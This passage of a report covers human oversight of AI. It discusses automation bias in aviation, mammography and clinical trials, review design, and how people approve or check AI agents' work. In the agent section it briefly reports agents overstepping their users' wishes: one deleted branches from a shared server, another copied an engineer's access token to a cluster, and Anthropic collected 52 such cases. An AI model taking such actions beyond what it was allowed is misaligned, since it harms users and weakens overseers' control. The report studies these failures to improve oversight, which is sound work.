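In a separate calculation that left out fatigue, Turan treated letting through one of the most dangerous actions as 50 times as bad as a needless review. Under those assumptions, the best policy was to send almost everything to the reviewer. In the simulation with a tiring reviewer, that policy was always worse than reviewing about two-thirds to three-quarters of the actions.

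No people took part in the simulation, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption about fatigue. That assumption is severe. The catch rate of a simulated reviewer with a capacity of 50 has fallen to 20% by the 90th action, while the English specialists showed no decline over 200 cases. The simulation is too generous in another way, because its reviewer never makes a mistake when fresh. Turan also chose difficult actions, which partly explains the high miss rates. The simulation is a reason to measure how reviewers' catch rate changes with their workload before lowering a threshold, but it can't show where the firm's threshold should be.

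### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that routing can work comes from MASAI, a breast-screening trial in south-west Sweden. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it.

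1. One radiologist read each scan that scored from 1 to 9.
2. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, which was 7.2% of the total.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after they had looked at the scan themselves.
4. The system labelled the riskiest 1% or so as extra high risk. The instructions were to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
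5. If the software failed to score a scan, it went through the standard procedure with two radiologists.

The system was set up to give each score to about a tenth of scans rather than to output probabilities. This made the workload easier to predict.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
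| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main measure, in the last row, was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one (or within two years). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

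The difference could easily be due to chance, since the AI group's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than the standard group's. The result met the trial's non-inferiority test, which allowed a rate up to 20% higher, but did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is therefore stronger than the evidence.

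Gommers and colleagues also report that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. The total in each group is the cancers found at screening plus the interval cancers. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. The AI group's figure would still have been 78.4% if it had had 93 interval cancers, like the standard group. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the woman, though they included none of the least aggressive grade of non-invasive cancer.

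The trial can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks on the scans, but several features probably helped. One is that the AI concentrated the cases that needed most attention. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a report on the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) found one cancer in every 14 scans that scored 10, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary screening. The researchers wanted radiologists to know the scores because they expected them to look harder at high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. Showing radiologists the scores uses the prevalence effect to direct their attention, whereas threshold B dilutes the queue with harmless messages.

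The radiologists also remained willing to overrule the system. They recalled only 39% of the women whose scans it had labelled extra high risk, which kept false alarms down. Most were experienced, and 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 scans a year. Hernström and colleagues compare the trial with two other studies, where AI support raised detection by only 4% to 5%. They suggest that the gain in Sweden may have been larger because the software was different and because radiologists saw the AI's information while they read.

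The results may not carry over to other clinics, because the trial used one AI system and one make of scanner, and one unit read all the scans. Radiologists might also come to rely on the system more as they get used to it.

MASAI avoided the problem of confident errors by having a person read every scan. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 36 of the 244 cancers radiologists found were in scans the AI scored below 10, including six in the 30,464 scans it scored 7 or less. Letting the AI clear those 30,464 scans alone would have saved about two-thirds of the readings in that group, but missed the six cancers at that screening. The firm can't read all its messages, so it has already accepted a similar trade-off.

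## Designing review so that people do not simply accept the model's recommendation

Reviewers usually see the model's recommendation along with the case. The radiologists in the Swedish trial often overruled it, but reviewers in many experiments have deferred to the model far more. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that human-in-the-loop designs rely on people to review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

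Automation bias causes two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on a machine's wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, a moderator reading the random sample of unflagged messages would make an error of omission by passing a real threat that the classifier had missed.

### The aviation experiments

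Much of the early evidence comes from simulated flying. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students do a simplified version of a pilot's work. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the map and gauges never were.

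Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the average results.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
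| **Correct responses, of all 100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, but the aided group still got more events right overall.

Professional pilots also follow false alarms. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Asking reviewers is therefore a poor way to find out whether they check the machine's advice.

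### Why people follow wrong advice

Skitka and colleagues considered several explanations for why people accept a computer's recommendations. One is that checking takes effort, which also leads annotators to accept wrong suggestions. Another is that people tend to work less hard in a group than alone, and may treat the computer as a group member. People may also feel less responsible for the result when they share a task with the computer, or see it as an authority that knows better than they do.

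In the flight experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds, as did students who believed that it made them more accurate. But on average the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. The links between students' beliefs and their errors come from only 39 people, and a student who had relied on the aid might have decided afterwards that it must have been responsible.

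Skitka then tested whether people see the contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. She asked 70 students to imagine a flight on which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. She also told them how reliable each source was. The students generally believed the more reliable source and showed no preference for the computer. Similar tests about a car and a nuclear power plant also found no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that students in the flight simulator had followed wrong instructions because they had not checked the gauges.

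Answering a written question is much easier than flying, so these tests can't establish what busy people do. Eye-tracking evidence is consistent with their results, though. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which an AI wrongly passed mammograms that showed cancer. The median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at those scans less often and for less time.

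If reviewers' mistakes come mostly from not looking at the evidence against a recommendation, a good design shows them that evidence by default. The message-screening firm could show the preceding conversation beside each flagged message, so that a moderator can see that a "threat" is a joke without opening another window.

In Skitka's car and power-plant tests, students also leaned toward acting when one source recommended action and the other recommended doing nothing, whether the advice to act came from the computer or the gauges. In the power-plant test, this preference was strongest when doing nothing might endanger people's health. Reviewers may likewise lean toward accepting a flag that recommends removing a threatening message.

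### When relying on the machine is sensible

It is reasonable for reviewers to rely on the model to some extent. Suppose a moderator reads an ambiguous message whose wording is ten times as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones. Under threshold A, the classifier flags 160 harmful and 490 harmless messages a day, and leaves 40 harmful and 9,310 harmless messages unflagged. If this message is flagged, the odds that it is harmful are 10 × 160 to 490, a probability of about 77%. If it is unflagged, the odds are 10 × 40 to 9,310, a probability of about 4%.

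A moderator who removes a message if it is flagged, and passes it otherwise, is weighing the evidence correctly, though some of these decisions will be wrong. An observer who counted only the wrong decisions would attribute them to automation bias.

The calculation treats the flag and the wording as separate pieces of evidence. If the classifier flagged the message because of that wording, the moderator is counting the same evidence twice, and 77% is too high. Moderators help most when they use information the classifier lacks, such as the history between the two people.

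How often reviewers accept recommendations is a poor measure of how well they judge them. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that, for AI that advises clinicians, measures such as trust, reliance, acceptance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fail to show when the AI is useful.

### Physicians with faulty AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. They saw a suggested rating for each scan, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were all right for the first ten scans and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows the share of scans that radiologists rated correctly.

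| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the system when it rated a scan as more suspicious than it was. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans the system had mislabelled.

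The study did not include radiologists reading unaided, as Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes. Some of the 12 scans may have been hard to rate even without a suggestion, in which case the wrong advice caused less of the gap than the table implies. However, *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2003 experiment in which physicians reading electrocardiograms were more accurate with correct advice than with no advice, but far less accurate with wrong advice.

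Advice from a language model can mislead physicians too, even when consulting it is optional. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult conventional sources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

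Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given error-free ones scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on each were about 28 points lower. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The trial had no unaided group, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice but not that it is worse than none.

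A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, examined what happens when a system gets worse during use. According to Neely's (2026) commentary on the trial, *A human in the loop is not a control*, an AI helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds while the researchers cut its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% noticed it when asked directly.

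Since the AI was always wrong in the last stage, physicians who were right 58% of the time must have overruled it on most sounds. Yet most of them did not conclude that it had broken down. The firm would therefore do better to track how often its moderators overrule the classifier than to count on them to report that it is failing. A rise in that rate across the team may be a sign of a problem that no single moderator has recognised.

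The trial is a severe test because systems rarely fail so abruptly, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the last stage deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues, which may itself have made the task harder.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when people accept an AI's answer in place of their own reasoning, without checking it. They gave 359 people seven puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong. Two-thirds could consult a chatbot, which randomly gave either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one, with a short explanation.

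Participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer without it. Accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people who could use it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

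The chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. A chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would therefore have helped on average, if people had followed it as often as they did here. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice, but they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

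Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although half of its answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found a similar problem even when people had a reason to be accurate. A reviewer who feels sure is unlikely to ask a colleague. The firm may have moderators pass messages they are unsure about to a senior moderator, but this works only if they recognise their doubt.

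### Rejecting good advice

People can also rely on a machine too little. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) defines algorithm aversion as the tendency to distrust or reject an algorithm's advice even when it has proved better than human judgment. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found in 2015 that people became less willing to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. In 2018 they reported that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

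People can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias, because they can only turn against a system over errors they notice. Most of the physicians in the heart-sound trial did not notice that the AI was failing. But a moderator who learns that the classifier has deleted a bereaved parent's message may distrust the classifier for months.

Reviewers who distrust the model more can catch more of its errors and still make worse decisions overall, because they also reject more of its good advice, as the sceptical workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment did. A remedy for automation bias has to help reviewers tell right advice from wrong advice, which general scepticism doesn't do.

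Reviewers may also accept advice selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested this in the Netherlands by giving people a prediction about an employee and asking whether they would act on it. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's, so the study found no automation bias in that sense. In one experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow negative advice when it fitted a stereotype about the employee's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

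Selective adherence did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They ran it soon after a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which officials relied on an algorithm that discriminated against some families. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. It is therefore uncertain how common selective adherence is among working officials, and that alertness may fade.

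If the firm's moderators accepted most flags on messages written in one dialect and rejected most flags on similar messages in another, their overall rate of overruling the model might look normal. The firm can look for this difference by comparing decisions on messages that have similar scores but come from different groups of users.

### Explanations

There is only weak evidence that reviewers spot wrong advice more easily when the system gives its reasons, although many designers assume they do. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust but may also lead them to trust incorrect recommendations too much. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers even though these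 came with a rationale.

An explanation usually gives the evidence for a recommendation but not the evidence against it. A reader who doesn't know the subject has little to compare the explanation with. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which physicians used an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. But physicians also deferred strongly if they saw the explanation before forming a view.

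Explanations may be more useful if the reviewer can check them quickly. If the explanation is "This message mentions the recipient's home address," the moderator can find that phrase and see whether the sender is a stalker or a courier. An explanation such as "This message resembles past threats" gives the moderator nothing to check. The firm would still have to test whether checkable explanations raise its moderators' catch rate, because plausible wording may persuade them even when the phrase is innocent.

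### Confidence ratings and nudges

Another approach is to show reviewers how likely each recommendation is to be right, which Dratsch suggested after the mammography study, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. But reviewers would probably look even less at the model's confident errors, a drawback shared by the coloured edges in the box-drawing experiment by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues.

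Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, avoided using the model's own confidence. They repeated the design of the earlier ChatGPT trial with 72 physicians trained in AI and a newer model, GPT-5.1, and again put errors into three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two nudges, which are cues that steer people's attention without restricting their choices:

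- a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to set their expectations
- a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light, which averaged the judgments of three other language models.

Physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the nudges together, so it can't show which of them helped, but the traffic light is the more likely cause because it showed physicians which cases to examine.

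In a second aviation experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested a simpler prompt by adding the word "Verify" to every instruction the aid gave to half of them. It made no difference to either kind of error. This may be because a prompt that appears every time does not tell people when to be careful, and they soon learn to ignore it.

The traffic light helps only if the other models spot the error. They may be good at spotting errors that researchers have planted, but in live use different models often make the same mistakes, as Schroeder and colleagues found when they scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's. A mistake that all the models shared would get a green light, and the physician would have even less reason to question it. The firm could try the method with a second classifier trained on different data, and measure how often the two disagree on messages the first one gets wrong.

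### Answering before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers who make their own decision before seeing the model's recommendation can't anchor on it or simply accept it. Researchers call this and similar methods cognitive forcing. The MASAI trial used a version of it by telling radiologists to look at each scan before displaying the AI's marks, but it did not test that instruction separately.

Studies of the method conflict. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an experiment with 199 people and found that cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation together. Similarly, in research described by Columbia DBMI, physicians and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. In the heart-sound trial, however, physicians who formed their own view first did no better overall. In the last stage,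 when the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

Several things could explain this. Buçinca and colleagues tested three kinds of forcing, but only one asked people to answer before seeing the recommendation. The other two made people wait for it or request it, so the result supports slowing people down in general more clearly than it supports having them answer first. They also measured reliance on wrong advice, and people can defer less without becoming more accurate. The heart-sound trial was small, so chance may account for some of the 13-point gap.

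The method also depends on the quality of the first answer. A physician who misjudges a heart sound and then sees the AI give the same wrong answer may take the agreement as confirmation. Answering first probably helps most when people can judge well unaided but would otherwise not bother to, and least when they can hardly work out the answer from the evidence.

Forcing reviewers to think before they accept a recommendation has drawbacks. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and that the designs helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than others. These designs also make people less likely to accept good advice, which matters more as the model gets more accurate.

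When a message appears in the queue, moderators know that the classifier flagged it, but the firm can hide the score and suggested category until they have decided. It can also mix the 100 unflagged messages it samples each day into the queue without marking them, so that moderators read them as carefully as the others. The system could then ask for a second look when a moderator passes a message with a very high score or removes one that only just crossed the threshold. If 40 messages a day met either condition and each took a minute, the second look would use about 6% of the moderators' time.

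### Training

Telling people to check the machine's advice seems to do little. In Skitka's second experiment, students who were told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and students who were told they must verify them followed 3.31. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Only this last group did significantly better, and it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

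Training had no effect on omission errors. This makes sense if these errors come from not watching the gauges. Students can remember the warning when the aid gives a wrong instruction, but they have no such cue when it fails to announce an event.

The 44 physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of AI training and still followed flawed advice, so a training certificate is poor evidence that a reviewer will catch errors. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

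People's own experience with a system may matter more than what instructors tell them. The radiologists in the mammography study first saw ten correct suggestions, which gave them a reason to trust the system before it made mistakes. But in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the accuracy of the first three suggestions made no difference, so a few early errors may not be enough to keep people alert. The firm could include wrong flags throughout its training exercises and tell moderators whether they were right immediately after each decision.

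### Accountability and feedback

If people follow a machine because they feel less responsible for the result, holding them accountable for it should help, but experiments have had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified friends and enemies in a simulated battle using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

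Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect, although pilots who felt accountable did check the automation more. Pilots already answer for the safety of their passengers, so an experimenter's demand may add little, whereas students may otherwise have no reason to care. The pilots also brought their sense of accountability with them, and careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, so a firm can't conclude that making moderators sign their decisions will make them careful.

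Feedback has stronger support. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half of the participants got a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. That half rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't separate their effects. But when Beck and colleagues offered only a bonus, to the most accurate tenth of their workers, it made no difference, which suggests that most of the improvement came from feedback.

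Even with both, people followed wrong advice more often than not. Immediate feedback is also harder to give on a live case than on a puzzle, because nobody may learn the right answer for weeks, if ever. A moderator who approves a fraudulent message may hear nothing unless the victim complains. The firm can still give prompt feedback on messages whose correct labels it already knows, and it can tell moderators the outcome of each appeal against their decisions.

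## Having a person approve or check an AI agent's work

An AI agent takes many actions before anyone knows whether the result is right. It plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a command line or a web browser, reads the outcome and plans the next step. Suppose the message-screening firm has an agent that deals with repeat offenders. For each account, the agent reads the message history, looks up earlier complaints, chooses a penalty, suspends the account and emails its owner.

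People usually check an AI agent's work in one of two ways. A permission prompt stops the agent before an action until a person allows or refuses it. A review happens after the work is finished, as when a programmer reads an agent's code before adding it to a product. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, explains that neither check can replace the other because the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. An agent can delete somebody's files while writing a correct program, or write a faulty program without taking any harmful action.

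Nearly all the research is about programming, where people can often test the result and undo a mistake. The firm has fewer safeguards, since it can restore a suspended account but can't unsend the email.

### Why agents strain both checks

If the firm's agent handles 40 accounts a day and takes 12 actions on each, approving every action would mean answering 480 prompts a day. At 30 seconds each, they would take a moderator four hours. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, notes that some users of coding agents let the agents act without asking because the users would otherwise face hundreds of prompts a session.

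Many prompts also leave out facts a person needs. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some only ask whether to allow the action. Users have to work out what the command will do. A moderator who sees only a request to suspend account 20418 can't tell that the account belongs to the charity that reposts abusive messages to report them.

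The user's review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports of mishandled files. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information (a few cases involved both). Because the collection contains only mishaps, it can't show how often a prompt prevented one.

Agents also act faster than people can follow. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can reach its limit before people have time to intervene. The person answering the agent's prompts is often doing other work at the same time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that this person must judge each request as an expert would, remember what the agent has already done and foresee the consequences of the next step.

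Reviewing an agent's work after it is finished avoids interruptions, but the reviewer starts out knowing less about it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 developers described how they oversee coding agents. Some found an agent's code slower to read than their own, and one compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. When they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they had to reread everything because the agent might have changed other parts too.

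### How often people refuse a request

According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*) and 97% by August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. Measuring carelessness requires checking how often users approve requests that are known to be harmful.

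Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid developers. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command in a test environment and recorded whether the developer approved it. The developers didn't know which behaviour the test was measuring. Anthropic compared their decisions with those of its classifier, an AI system that judges whether an action is safe.

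| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Developer approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention after many prompts, only partly explains why developers approved dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and 5% of those that appeared after 50 prompts, so even early on they approved about five in six.

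The test may understate how well people protect their own work. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and some may have assumed that no command could do real damage in a test environment. Anthropic also makes the product, and published the comparison when it announced that automatic checking would become the default. But even if the testers had refused four times as many commands, they would have refused 54%, still far fewer than the classifier blocked.

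People seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code can show its user a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single prompts. A plan describes the whole job while it is still easy to change. However, developers may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

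Users also change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Anthropic calls this a gradual accumulation of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may instead come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

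### When people do stop an agent

People have sometimes refused an agent's action that would have done harm. To test its classifier, Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. Employees refused some of these when the agent asked for permission, while others were discovered only afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say how many were in each group, so the collection can't be used to calculate how often people catch such actions.

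Other actions got through. In incidents the company logged, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate versions of a project's code) from a shared server, and another copied an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster. Anthropic's employees probably understand its agents' behavior better than most users do.

Most of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent work. They usually gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, then looked at the result. One had found that correcting an agent partway through didn't get it back on track, and so would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

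### Reviewers who approve more over time

There is some evidence that people check finished work less closely as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied reviews on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. When an agent submits a change there, a reviewer can approve it, request changes or just comment. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes from agents. They wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

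| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The rise in approval is smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. About half the reviewers approved more often in the second half, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

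Yu and colleagues could rule out some innocent explanations. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' changes had not become smaller either. But the researchers had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study, so reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because it had improved.

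They think habituation is the more likely explanation, because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to write fewer comments. This is weak evidence, since reviewers comment mostly on problems, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Counting the defects that reviewers let through at each stage would show which explanation is right.

### Defects that pass the automatic tests

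Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues counted defects in a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 programmers used an agent to complete six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic tests in two others because of a fault. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but had a hidden defect. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

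The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Programmers who missed defects had usually done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required tests, but often their extra checks couldn't have exposed the defect. For example, one program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases programmers produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of these they didn't recognise what it meant, and in another four they saw the defect but failed to fix it.

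Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came directly after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so the real drop may be much smaller. Across the whole experiment, the programmers fixed about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

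Participants improved more clearly between the two rounds of the experiment, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first and 51% in the second. After the first round, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done. The improvement may partly reflect practice, but it also fits the evidence that feedback helps reviewers more than warnings do. Participants' confidence did not fall to match their performance, and those who missed a defect in the second round were almost as confident as those who fixed one.

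### Reading the record of what an agent did

Giving reviewers a clearer trace, or record of the agent's steps, can also help them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that uses a web browser, in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants used the existing trace, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. People found the trace long and repetitive, and several had doubts about the agent's work but didn't check it.

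In the second study, the researchers tried shorter summaries. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the steps looked reasonable, which suggests that a tidy account of the process can mislead people.

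The third study compared the original trace with a version that added the list of requirements and linked each item to the evidence. People who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new version, compared with 271 with the original. But the reported results imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either version. When people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher with the new version, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The new version put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported having met, even when it hadn't, and this may have reassured people.

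These samples are small, and newer agents make fewer mistakes. Fewer wrong answers should therefore get through, but reviewers may be more likely to miss each one, because people miss targets more often when they are rare.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that working developers relied on similar signs. The developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed the output for anything odd. They also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. This is a sensible use of limited time if the developer judges the stakes correctly, but the hidden-defect experiment shows that a passing test can prove little.

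### Fewer and larger approvals

The firm could replace its 480 daily prompts with one decision per account. The agent would read the records and prepare the suspension and the email, and the moderator would then see the history, the penalty and the draft together. At three minutes each, 40 decisions would take two hours instead of four, and the moderator would have six times as long for each decision as for each prompt now.

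Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batch review because it lets people judge related actions together. It also makes their combined effect easier to see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing this effect in individual prompts by linking each request to the earlier steps and stating what they add up to.

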